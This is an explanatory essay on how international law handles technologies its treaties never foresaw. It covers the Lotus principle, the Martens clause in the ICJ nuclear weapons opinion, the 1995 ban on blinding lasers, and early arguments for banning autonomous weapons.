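# How international law handles AI capabilities that its treaties never foresaw

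## What international law does when no treaty mentions a technology

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another, and states have written much of it down in treaties. Most of the treaties that bear on artificial intelligence (AI) are older than the technology. The Geneva Conventions, which protect the victims of war, date from 1949, and Additional Protocol I, which updated them for wars between states, dates from 1977. The conventions against biological and chemical weapons date from 1972 and 1993. None of these texts mentions AI, but the cases lawyers now face include software that proposes targets to a commander, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that enter computer networks in other countries.

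Yordanova, in *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts*, describes the law of war as reactive, meaning that states write the rule after the weapon appears. A new kind of bullet that the Russian military invented in 1863 led to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced small explosive projectiles. Poison gas in the First World War led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Yordanova adds that governments have become much less willing to make binding multilateral treaties outside trade and finance. If that is right, they will have to rely more on existing principles for AI than they did for gas.

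### Where the rules come from

Lawyers usually start from Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. The article, reproduced in UC Law SF's *International Law Research Guide*, requires the Court to apply treaties, custom and general principles of law. The Court uses earlier judgments and the writings of leading scholars to work out what those rules are.

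A treaty is a written agreement between states. It binds the states that consent to it, usually by signing and ratifying it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires those states to carry it out in good faith. A state that does not consent has no duties under the treaty itself.

Customary international law can bind a state even when no treaty does. Under the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a customary rule requires a general practice that states accept as law. By 1996 no state had used a nuclear weapon in war for fifty years, which looks like a general practice. But states disagreed profoundly about whether the law required this restraint, so the International Court of Justice could not find a customary ban in its advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

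Custom and treaties also influence each other, as Crawford notes in *The sources of international law*. For example, *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins* (1996), from the nuclear case, cites the Nuremberg tribunal's 1946 ruling that the 1907 Hague rules on land warfare had become custom by 1939. But custom is a poor source of law for a technology that is a few years old, because few states have any practice yet, and those that do often keep it secret.

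General principles are the least familiar of the sources of international law. In 2026 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying the law, adopted conclusions on them. Its drafting text, *General principles of law* (2025), recognises principles that derive from national legal systems and principles that may form within the international system. A standard example is the principle that a final judgment settles the matter between the parties. The Commission's records describe a gap-filling role for both kinds, which could make them useful for new technology, but they have filled few gaps in practice. Commenting on the drafts, the UAE Mission to the UN pointed out that the ICJ has very rarely referred to such principles, and then mainly on points of procedure.

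International law has no world legislature. States make treaties, and custom comes from what states do. Each state also initially decides for itself what its obligations mean. A court can rule on a dispute between states only if they have agreed to let it. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the ICJ's predecessor, heard the *Lotus* case because France and Turkey signed a special agreement to submit it. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on a legal question, but the opinion is advice to the body that asked for it.

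Enforcement is even weaker. The Security Council can authorise measures up to military force, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Otherwise, an injured state has to protest, negotiate, retaliate within legal limits or find a court with jurisdiction. Companies that develop AI are not parties to these treaties, so a treaty duty normally binds them only if a state writes it into national law.

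### How to read an old treaty

If states cannot agree on a new treaty, much depends on how they interpret the old one. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention sets the basic rule that an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith and gives its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context means the rest of the text, including the preamble and annexes, and any related agreement the parties made when they concluded the treaty.

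The interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, any later practice in applying it that shows their agreement, and other rules of international law that apply between them. Under Article 32, the interpreter may use drafting records to confirm a reading or to settle the meaning when it would otherwise be obscure or absurd.

Suppose someone asks whether the word "weapon" in a 1977 treaty covers software that ranks targets for a commander. The word's ordinary meaning suggests that it doesn't, since the software injures nobody by itself. But the treaty may also use broader terms alongside "weapon", such as means or methods of warfare, and a purpose of keeping unlawful tools off the battlefield would support a wider reading. If every party had for years treated such software as covered by the treaty, that would probably settle the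 question. If five parties had done so and the rest had stayed silent, lawyers would argue about whether the silence amounted to agreement.

Most of the relevant treaties belong to international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties fight wars. The rule of distinction requires parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm.

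Most of what these rules require depends on how a force uses a weapon, but Higgins concluded that a weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at a military objective alone.

### Three kinds of gap

International humanitarian law applies to new weapons. In its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the established rules apply to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future", and noted that no state in the proceedings had argued otherwise. So when no treaty mentions a technology, that alone does not show what, if anything, the law is missing.

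Sometimes international law has no rule. No treaty limits how capable frontier models may be, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. States also have no settled practice on such limits that could amount to customary law.

More often, a rule clearly applies, but nobody can say with confidence what it requires. For example, a commander must weigh the expected civilian harm before an attack. If an autonomous weapon system selects its target six hours after the commander activates it, it is unclear how much the commander had to know when activating it, and about which possible targets.

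Harm can also continue when a rule applies and everyone understands and follows it. The proportionality test applies to one attack at a time. Suppose a decision-support system, software that analyses data or proposes actions for a human to decide on, lets an army carry out ten times as many attacks. Each attack may pass the test, but the test does not cover the total number of civilians who die.

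These situations call for different remedies. Careful interpretation can help when a rule is unclear. It helps much less when a clear rule measures the wrong thing, because the accepted reading is already correct and states would have to change the rule itself. Where no rule exists, the outcome depends on what the law presumes by default.

### Whether silence means permission

On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey had jurisdiction only if a rule of international law granted it, while Turkey argued that it could exercise jurisdiction as long as it broke no such rule.

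The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules binding on states come from their own free will, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". Lawyers drew from this the Lotus principle, that states may do whatever international law does not forbid.

Under the same judgment, a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule allows it. People who invoke the judgment tend to leave out this limit. The Court recognised a freedom to act at home, in that case to try a man in a Turkish court for something that happened at sea. It is harder to say whether a state exercises power abroad when it uses software to act on a machine there.

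States later reversed the specific result through treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982, which confined criminal jurisdiction over collisions on the high seas to the state whose flag the accused's ship flies and the accused's own state. The broader principle survived, in some disrepute. Serdy (2026), a legal scholar and former government official, defends the judgment and makes two points that bear on new technology. The first is that the absence of a ban on some conduct does not create a positive right to engage in it, or excuse a state that breaks another rule in doing so. The second is that international law contains far more prohibitions now than it did in 1927, so the principle leaves states much less room.

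The opposing view is that silence does not mean permission. The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) puts it most strongly. It argues that in a case like that of nuclear weapons, a state acts unlawfully unless international law authorises the act, and "the mere absence of prohibition is not enough". His reason was the scale of the possible harm. Since a legal system exists to preserve civilisation, he argued, nobody should presume that it leaves states free to end civilisation. He confined the argument to "a case of this kind", so it does not create a general presumption against new technology.

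Simma (2010) gave a more moderate version in *Declaration of Judge Simma*. The ICJ had advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not violate international law, after checking only whether the law prohibited it. Simma called this approach an "old, tired view of international law". Besides forbidding or permitting an act, he argued, international law may be deliberately silent about it or may merely tolerate it, which for him meant calling the act "not illegal" without calling it legal.

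The Lotus side more accurately describes how the International Court of Justice has treated weapons. The Court found in 1996 that no rule makes a weapon's lawfulness depend on specific authorisation, and that states outlaw weapons by prohibiting them. On the other side, Shahabuddeen was in dissent on the main question, and Simma wrote only for himself. But the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to, because the general rules of IHL bind every use of every weapon in armed conflict. Any freedom that the Lotus principle confers is therefore limited to what those rules leave open.

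### When a court finds no answer

A court may also find that it cannot tell what the law is, which lawyers call a *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear"). The leading example is again the nuclear opinion. The General Assembly had asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The International Court of Justice answered that the threat or use would generally be contrary to IHL, but that it could not conclude whether either would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the President's casting vote carried it.

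Judge Higgins thought the Court should not have given such an answer, because a *non liquet*, a finding that the law does not settle the question, is no part of its jurisprudence. She argued that self-defence and IHL are both well-developed bodies of law, and that the breadth of their principles is no excuse, since judges are there to apply broad principles to particular situations. If two rules conflict, a judge has to say which prevails and why. Judge Vereshchetin defended the outcome, arguing that a court giving advice must state the law as it finds it, including any gaps, and may not fill them. His argument has some force where no rule exists, but it is harder to accept for the nuclear opinion, where the Court had just identified the relevant rules and held that they applied.

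The judges disagreed about what their failure to answer meant. For Judge Guillaume, if the law was silent, states remained free to act as they saw fit, which is the Lotus principle. Bedjaoui (1996), in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, took the opposite view of the same paragraph, although his casting vote had carried it. He wrote that the Court had found the use of nuclear weapons neither legal nor illegal, and that no state should see in this "any authorization whatever to act as they please". A *non liquet* thus leaves unsettled whether states are free to act by default. Simma also insisted on distinguishing it from deliberate silence, in which the law is clear and does not regulate the matter.

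### Three tools for filling gaps

The Martens clause is one safeguard for cases that no treaty covers. It keeps people under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. States first adopted this treaty provision in 1899 and repeated it in Additional Protocol I.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies before anyone uses a weapon. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this an Article 36 review.

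States and courts also interpret old rules to cover new facts. They may give a treaty term its present meaning rather than its meaning at signature (evolutionary interpretation), or rely on what the parties have since done in applying the treaty (subsequent practice).

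## The Martens clause applied to nuclear weapons and blinding lasers

The current version of the Martens clause is in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I. Under this clause, combatants and civilians "remain under the protection and authority of the principles of international law" in cases that neither the Protocol nor another international agreement covers. Those principles derive from established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

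The Martens clause invokes custom, humanity and public conscience. Lawyers agree that custom binds states, but they have disagreed for more than a century about whether the other two can. If they can, a court could find a new weapon unlawful because the world finds it abhorrent, before any state has drafted a treaty. Otherwise, the clause adds little to the rules states already have.

### A compromise over civilians who resist

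The clause takes its name from Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and professor of international law. In 1874, governments at a conference in Brussels discussed a code of land warfare based on his proposals but adopted only a non-binding declaration. Martens brought the code back at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where he chaired the commission on the laws of land war.

The talks nearly failed over civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Ticehurst, 1997) recounts that the large military powers wanted to treat them as *francs-tireurs*, irregular fighters whom an army could execute. Smaller states, which had more reason to fear occupation, wanted them to count as lawful combatants. *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause* (Ivanenko, 2022) adds that the smaller states threatened to walk out and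 that Martens had one night to find a solution. The next morning he proposed a passage for the preamble, and the delegates later adopted the convention unanimously.

The passage did not settle the dispute, because the convention's articles still gave no combatant status to civilians who rose up in territory already under occupation. In the preamble, the parties placed whatever the articles left out under the principles of international law and said they did not want to leave unforeseen cases to the "arbitrary judgment of military commanders".

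Historians interpret this episode differently. Ivanenko sees it as the culmination of thirty years of work on humane rules of war. Rotem Giladi, whose abstract appears in Legal History Blog's *Giladi on the Origins of the Martens Clause* (2014), finds it ironic because the drafters meant the opposite of what their words literally said. The international lawyer Antonio Cassese also thought that Martens wanted to break a diplomatic deadlock and had no humanitarian aim. Ivanenko's own account includes a detail that supports the sceptics. Martens did not discuss the clause in his later scholarly writing, including the 1905 edition of his textbook, which would be odd if he thought he had created a new source of law.

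But later states could give the clause more weight than Martens did. They repeated it in the 1907 Hague Convention on land war. They also put a version in the withdrawal articles of the four 1949 Geneva Conventions, so that a state leaving a convention would still have the duties the clause describes. The 1973 draft of Additional Protocol I had the clause in its preamble, and the diplomatic conference moved it into Article 1. Unlike a preamble, which mainly guides interpretation, an article binds the parties, so this move is probably the best evidence that states wanted the clause to have some legal effect. States also dropped the opening words of 1899, "until a more complete code of the laws of war is issued", which had made the clause look temporary.

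### Five readings of the clause

Suppose a state builds a weapon that no treaty mentions and on which states have no settled practice. What the clause does about it depends on how one reads the clause. Ticehurst distinguishes narrow, wider and widest readings, and Paulina Rob, a researcher at the University of Cologne, divides them further in Articles of War's *Revisiting Customary IHL Series*. The main ones are these:

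| Reading | What the clause adds | Effect on the new weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Custom still binds states after they conclude a treaty | None, because no custom exists yet |
| Reverse *Lotus* | A state may not infer permission from a gap in the law | The state cannot rely on the gap, but no rule forbids the weapon either |
| Aid to interpretation | An unclear rule takes its more humane meaning | A vague existing rule may turn out to cover the weapon |
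| Looser test for custom | Strong statements of legal belief can make up for thin practice | Enough declarations against the weapon may amount to a ban |
| Independent source | Humanity and public conscience bind states directly | A court may find the weapon unlawful without a treaty or custom |

Shahabuddeen made the fullest case for the independent source in his 1996 dissent. He started from the ICJ's own acceptance that the clause is a rule of customary law. A rule has to require something, he argued, and a clause that is only a reminder of other rules requires nothing. He also relied on the 1977 wording, arguing that established custom is already binding on its own, so the references to humanity and public conscience must add something to it.

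Shahabuddeen inferred the drafters' intentions from the conduct of Auguste Beernaert, the Belgian delegate in 1899. Beernaert had objected to the draft articles on combatants, then announced that Martens's declaration allowed him to vote for them. (Ivanenko names a different Belgian, Édouard Descamps, as the objector.) Shahabuddeen reasoned that custom would have protected Belgian civilians with or without the declaration, so Beernaert must have thought that the declaration gave them something more. That is possible, but the vote is equally consistent with Beernaert needing a respectable reason to stop objecting.

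The argument from wording is better, but a reminder is more useful than Shahabuddeen suggests. Without one, a state could argue that the negotiators had decided to permit whatever they left out of a treaty. The clause rules out that inference even if it creates no new duty.

The wider readings also face the practical objection that their terms are vague. Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer whom Ticehurst quotes, called public conscience too vague to support a separate rule of law. The principles of humanity are less vague, but Ticehurst concedes that they largely repeat an existing limit, that an army may use no more force than its military aim requires. The wider readings therefore depend mostly on public conscience, for which the evidence is hardest to assess. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL, left the clause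 out of its 2005 study of customary rules because the clause's content was not developed in enough detail. Rob thinks a future edition should leave it out too, because she sees the clause as a rule about how to find and read other rules, which makes it a tool for lawyers and a poor candidate for a list of what soldiers may not do.

### What courts did with it

Judges have praised the clause more often than they have relied on it. In 1948 a United States military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Alfried Krupp and eleven other officials of his steel and arms company for plundering property in occupied countries and using forced labour. In a passage that Shahabuddeen quotes, the tribunal called the preamble to the 1907 convention "much more than a pious declaration". It held that the clause made usage, humanity and public conscience the legal yardstick for cases the specific provisions did not cover.

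This passage sounds like the independent-source reading, but it is an opinion about the clause and did not decide the case. The tribunal then explained that it hardly needed these general rules, because the Hague articles on property in occupied territory were clear, and it convicted Krupp of plunder under those articles.

*Prosecutor v. Kupreškić* (2000) is more useful, because the judges explained how the clause might work in practice. The case, before the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, concerned an attack in April 1993 on the Bosnian village of Ahmići, in which Bosnian Croat forces killed more than a hundred Muslim civilians. The trial chamber, with Cassese presiding, rejected the independent-source reading because state practice did not support it. It gave the clause a smaller role, holding that when a rule of IHL is not strict or precise enough, a court should define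 the rule's scope by reference to humanity and public conscience.

The chamber's example addresses the limit noted earlier, that the proportionality test applies to only one attack at a time. Suppose an army carries out a long series of attacks on military targets, each of which causes some civilian harm and is legally doubtful but not clearly unlawful. The chamber thought that a court might find the whole pattern unlawful because its cumulative effect endangers civilians too much.

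Later that year a committee advising the same tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia resisted the idea, arguing that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them. The two positions are not quite opposed, since the chamber was considering attacks of doubtful legality and the committee lawful ones. Still, the committee's response shows how little support the chamber's suggestion had among lawyers who had to apply it.

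The chamber also used the clause to loosen the test for custom. Although state practice was scarce, it found that custom forbids reprisals (otherwise unlawful attacks made in response to an enemy's violations) against civilians in a combat zone. It reasoned that pressure from humanity and public conscience can produce a customary rule even where practice is scant or inconsistent. At least one major military power disagreed: the United Kingdom had reserved a limited right to such reprisals when it ratified Additional Protocol I two years earlier. The chamber did not need this finding or the cumulative-effects example to condemn the attack on Ahmići, because deliberately killing civilians is unlawful on any reading of the law.

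### The nuclear weapons opinion

The Martens clause seemed ideally suited to nuclear weapons when the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about their legality. The Court first looked for a ban in existing treaties. Some states argued that the old prohibitions on poison and poison gas covered nuclear weapons, since radiation poisons people. The Court rejected this because the parties had always applied those terms to weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate. It also found that treaties on testing, possession and nuclear-free zones pointed towards a future ban but did not amount to one.

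The Court also found no customary ban. General Assembly resolutions had condemned any use of nuclear weapons since 1961, but several had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The Court saw a belief beginning to form that using nuclear weapons was illegal, but it found that the practice of deterrence hindered the emergence of a customary rule.

With no treaty or customary ban, the case depended on general principles of IHL and, potentially, on the Martens clause. Russia argued that the clause was redundant because its 1899 text applied only until states had a more complete code, which Russia thought they had completed in 1949 and 1977. The argument is weak because the states that wrote that code restated the clause in it. The Court dismissed the argument in passing, saying that the clause's "continuing existence and applicability is not to be doubted".

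The United Kingdom had a better argument. It accepted that the lack of a treaty ban does not by itself make nuclear weapons lawful. But it argued that the clause does not make them unlawful either, so anyone who claims they are unlawful must point to a customary rule. If there is none, the state may act. This combines the reminder reading with the *Lotus* principle. The United Kingdom added that a small nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas, or troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians.

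The Court referred to the clause three times. It first called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", but named no technology that the clause had restrained. Two paragraphs earlier, it had noted that new weapons since 1900 had made specific prohibitions necessary, which suggests that the clause had not been enough. In the second reference, it confirmed that the clause was already customary law before 1977 and so binds every state. In the third, it used the clause to affirm that IHL applies to nuclear weapons.

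The Court used the Martens clause to support the proposition that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, which no state in the case disputed, including the nuclear powers. Judge Schwebel, whose dissent stressed fifty years of nuclear deployment, also thought the clause implied that old principles cover later inventions.

The Court did not mention the Martens clause in the paragraphs that led to its conclusion. It found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules protecting civilians and forbidding unnecessary suffering, meaning injury to combatants beyond what a military aim requires. But it held that it could not be certain that every use would break those rules. It also did not accept the British scenario, because no state had specified when a limited strike would be justified or shown that it would not escalate. It then considered each state's right to survival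 and the policy of deterrence, and gave the inconclusive answer on self-defence described earlier.

The outcome could have depended on how the Court read the clause. If the clause is only a reminder of existing custom, it changes nothing, since the Court had found no specific customary ban. If it is a reverse *Lotus* principle, it would have stopped states from treating the lack of an answer as permission, but the Court did not draw even that conclusion. If it is an aid to interpretation, it could have resolved the Court's doubt in favour of a ban, because the doubt was about how existing rules applied. If it loosens the test for custom, the General Assembly's resolutions could have been enough to establish a ban despite the practice of deterrence.

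Shahabuddeen took the widest reading to its logical conclusion. He thought the Court should treat public conscience as a fact to be established from authoritative sources, such as a 1983 resolution that condemned nuclear war as contrary to "human conscience and reason". He considered the resolution good evidence of public conscience, even though it had not passed unanimously and so was poor evidence of custom. He rejected the worry that judges would be making law from public opinion, arguing that states had already made the law by adopting the clause and judges would only be applying its standard.

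Shahabuddeen's method would have let the Court reach a ban without predicting the effects of every possible strike. The Court could find that any use of nuclear weapons carries real risks of escalation, mass civilian death and harm to neutral countries, and then decide whether those risks are acceptable to the public conscience. But Shahabuddeen conceded that the answer ultimately depends on the views of states, which courts also examine to identify custom. The two tests therefore use much of the same evidence, though the conscience test has a lower threshold. It is unclear why a state that had openly rejected a customary rule should be bound by a rule of conscience based on the same votes. His best reply is the scale of the harm nuclear weapons could cause, which would not justify the same approach for most other weapons.

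*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* put less weight on votes. Weeramantry listed twenty-two effects of nuclear weapons, from cancers and genetic damage to a possible nuclear winter, and compared them with the principles of humanitarian law. He thought they conflicted so plainly that legal argument became "almost superfluous". He read the Martens clause as a sign that general principles underlay the specific rules and could govern cases the rules had missed.

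Weeramantry drew on Hindu, Buddhist, Jewish, Christian, Islamic and African traditions to show that these principles did not belong to one culture. In the Indian epic the *Ramayana*, Rama forbids a weapon that could wipe out the enemy's entire people, including those unable to fight. The Second Lateran Council of 1139 condemned the crossbow as "deadly and odious to God". These examples are good evidence that public conscience is not a modern Western invention, but weaker evidence that it restrains weapons, since Christian armies went on using crossbows for centuries. Weeramantry's list also describes large nuclear exchanges better than a single small warhead used at sea, which was the case the United Kingdom had chosen to defend.

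*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (Koroma, 1996) complains on its first page that the finding on self-defence needed the President's casting vote, and calls the finding unsustainable. Koroma, Shahabuddeen and Weeramantry voted against it because they thought the law already prohibited nuclear weapons. The other four opponents had different objections. Higgins, as described earlier, thought the Court had to give an answer, and Oda thought it should have refused the request. The seven-to-seven split therefore does not mean that half the Court wanted a ban, let alone that half wanted to derive one from the Martens clause.

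### How states came to ban blinding lasers

Nine months before the nuclear opinion, states banned blinding lasers, another weapon that the treaties of 1949 and 1977 do not mention. These lasers destroy the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. They can be aimed precisely and do not kill, so the rules that protect civilians from indiscriminate attack did little to restrict them.

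The first attempts to ban blinding lasers failed. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal because it would cause unnecessary suffering. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected. Most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an account by an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations.

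The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. The first was about whether armies were likely to acquire such weapons, and the second was about how lasers damage the eye. The third covered how blindness compares with other war injuries, because opponents of regulation argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The fourth brought together 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, and six scientists. They were divided on whether existing law already forbade blinding soldiers with lasers, but the vast majority wanted a specific treaty rule. They suggested adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons.

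On the widest reading of the Martens clause, experts who found blinding lasers abhorrent could have concluded that the law already banned them, and some probably did. But the ICRC found that many government officials had trouble accepting any limit on the harm an army may do to enemy soldiers in combat, and it decided to seek a treaty.

France's request for a conference to review the CCW created an opportunity to ban blinding lasers. The conference was meant to tighten the rules on landmines, and its agenda had room for a new protocol only because Sweden kept pressing for it. In August 1994, twelve of the thirteen states that spoke on the subject supported a ban on using lasers to blind. By January 1995, 25 states supported a ban, and the United States was the only delegation still opposed to having a protocol at all. Because the conference was likely to work by consensus, one opponent could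 block the protocol.

In September 1994 the ICRC took its case to the public with a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. It appealed to the conscience of humanity to act before lasers blinded soldiers too. Medical associations, organisations for the blind and veterans' groups joined the campaign. Stop Killer Robots (2014), a coalition against autonomous weapons, later stressed the role of the Martens clause, recalling that ICRC experts and campaigners had called blinding lasers contrary to the dictates of public conscience.

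In 1995 it became clear that these weapons existed. That spring Norinco, a Chinese arms company, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the weapon's main uses. The US Army was close to buying the Laser Countermeasure System, a laser mounted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to find and disable optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that Human Rights Watch exposed ten American laser programmes in May 1995, many for the first time, partly by obtaining an Army legal review under the Freedom of Information Act.

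The Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage and further contacts by the ICRC led the Pentagon to review its policy at a high level. Senator Patrick Leahy and two members of the House had already written to President Clinton supporting a ban, and 51 members of Congress signed a similar letter in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, Defense Secretary William Perry reversed the American position. The Pentagon would prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and would support a treaty against them. Perry also insisted that lasers for targeting, range-finding and other purposes were vital to American forces. On 5 October the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop its rifle-mounted laser programme, and on 13 October the conference adopted Protocol IV.

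### What Protocol IV forbids and what it leaves lawful

Article 1 follows the Pentagon's policy closely. It forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and forbids states to transfer them to anyone. Delegations disagreed about what "specifically" meant. France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. At the ICRC's urging, the negotiators spelled out that the ban applies whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several.

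The ban covers harm to the naked eye and to eyes corrected by glasses or contact lenses. Article 4 defines the harm as irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision below 20/200. A person with vision that poor cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. A specialist warned the delegates that this scale measures blur, while a laser destroys patches of the retina. The delegates kept the figure because no other internationally recognised measure existed, and one delegation said its weapons designers needed a number.

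Sweden originally wanted a simple rule against using any laser to blind people. The United Kingdom and the United States resisted, fearing that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder would face war crimes charges. Article 2 therefore puts the duty on states, which must take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness when they use other lasers, including training their forces. Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use of lasers, including use against optical equipment.

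Protocol IV still allows armies to use lasers to measure distances, mark targets and disable sensors. They may also use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, although, as Doswald-Beck points out, a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. The protocol does not ban the manufacture or stockpiling of blinding lasers either. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification measures, which there was no time to negotiate.

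The exception for optical equipment in Article 3 is the most awkward part. A laser aimed at a camera can destroy the sensor without touching the soldier's eyes, but a laser aimed at ordinary binoculars passes through without damaging them and burns the eyes behind them. Doswald-Beck argues that no one could honestly call such an injury incidental, so Article 3 should not excuse it. Her reading is persuasive, but it is not explicit in the text.

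Doswald-Beck calls this the first ban since 1868 on a weapon nobody had yet used on the battlefield. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) describes it more cautiously, as the first in over a century to precede wide deployment. The caution is sensible because British warships carried a laser dazzle sight in the early 1980s.

### Why lasers and not nuclear weapons

Human Rights Watch, which wants a similar ban on autonomous weapons, treats the laser protocol as evidence that the Martens clause can justify banning a weapon in advance. The clause can give states a reason to negotiate, but it is harder to show that it produced this ban. Doswald-Beck describes the bargaining over each article in detail and never mentions the clause. The arguments that changed the text were about range-finders, criminal liability and verification.

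State interests explain much of the difference in how states treated the two weapons. By 1995 the nuclear powers had based their defence policies on nuclear weapons for decades, and several allies relied on their protection. No army depended on blinding lasers, and the United States could give them up while keeping the lasers it valued. A ban would also help protect American soldiers, since a laser the size of a rifle would otherwise spread quickly. A Pentagon briefing in October 1995 described the ban as a chance to stop the proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon.

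The setting also mattered, because states in Vienna were negotiating a new rule and could bargain over its wording until every delegation accepted it, while the judges in The Hague had to state the existing law. A finding that existing law banned nuclear weapons would have meant that the defence policies of the Security Council's five permanent members rested on an unlawful threat. Even if Shahabuddeen had convinced the other judges, they might have hesitated to say so.

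The same conference's handling of landmines suggests that public conscience does not decide these matters. Mines had already maimed large numbers of civilians, and public outrage about them was far greater than about lasers. Yet SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that the Vienna session completed the laser protocol but failed to finish revising the landmine rules. States agreed on that revision only in May 1996, and it restricted mines, which armies already owned and wanted to keep, without banning them outright.

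Interests do not explain everything, though. American forces had a laser rifle ready for production, and the Pentagon still opposed any protocol in January 1995. Over the next eight months, the weapon's military value did not change, but it became a political liability as campaigners made the programmes public and members of Congress objected. The Pentagon then went further than the treaty text required by cancelling the rifle-mounted laser, which it could have defended as a device against optical equipment, a use Article 3 appears to allow. There were also signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from sale.

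Public conscience influenced the ban on blinding lasers, but it did so through political pressure, and against a weapon that governments could do without. Campaigners later made the same appeal against nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose preamble calls any use of them abhorrent to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. No state that possesses nuclear weapons has joined it.

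## The Martens clause and the negotiations on autonomous weapons

Campaigners invoked the Martens clause against autonomous weapons while these were still mostly hypothetical, hoping to repeat the success with blinding lasers. The fullest version of their argument is *Heed the Call*, which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published in August 2018. The report argues that weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control would fail both tests in the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. It calls on states to ban the development, production and use of such weapons before any army has them.

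The clause applies only to cases that no treaty covers, so Human Rights Watch first had to show a gap in existing treaties. It argued that IHL covers autonomous weapons only in general terms and has no provision on machines that select their own targets. Governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons dispute this.

### Whether a machine can be humane

Human Rights Watch interprets the principles of humanity as imposing a duty to treat people humanely and a duty to respect human life and dignity. Humane treatment requires compassion, which motivates a soldier to spare people, and judgement, which the soldier needs to work out how. A machine feels nothing, so it lacks the motive. Human Rights Watch also questions whether machines can exercise the judgement, citing a review by the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who found that attempts to program ethics into robots had worked only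 in constrained settings. Lawyers usually assess proportionality by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done, and Human Rights Watch doubts that anyone could program that judgement in advance.

The argument about judgement is weaker now than when the report was written. The report described weapons that run on "pre-programmed algorithms" and fail in complex situations, but AI systems that learn from data can now handle many situations that nobody programmed them for. How well they would weigh civilian harm against military advantage needs to be tested, and an objection based on a weapon's poor judgement weakens as that judgement improves.

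The argument about compassion is an odd legal argument, because international humanitarian law requires soldiers to hold their fire in certain cases but does not require them to feel anything. A soldier who spares a prisoner for fear of a court martial has complied. Human Rights Watch also concedes that machines are free of the fear and anger that lead soldiers to kill civilians. It counters with research by a former US Army Ranger, who found that people have a strong innate resistance to killing, but it offers no evidence about which effect is larger.

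According to the dignity argument, even a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon would violate human dignity, because dignity concerns how the decision to kill is made. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether machines should hold the power of life and death even if they could target properly. He thought giving them this power reduces people to "zeros and ones".

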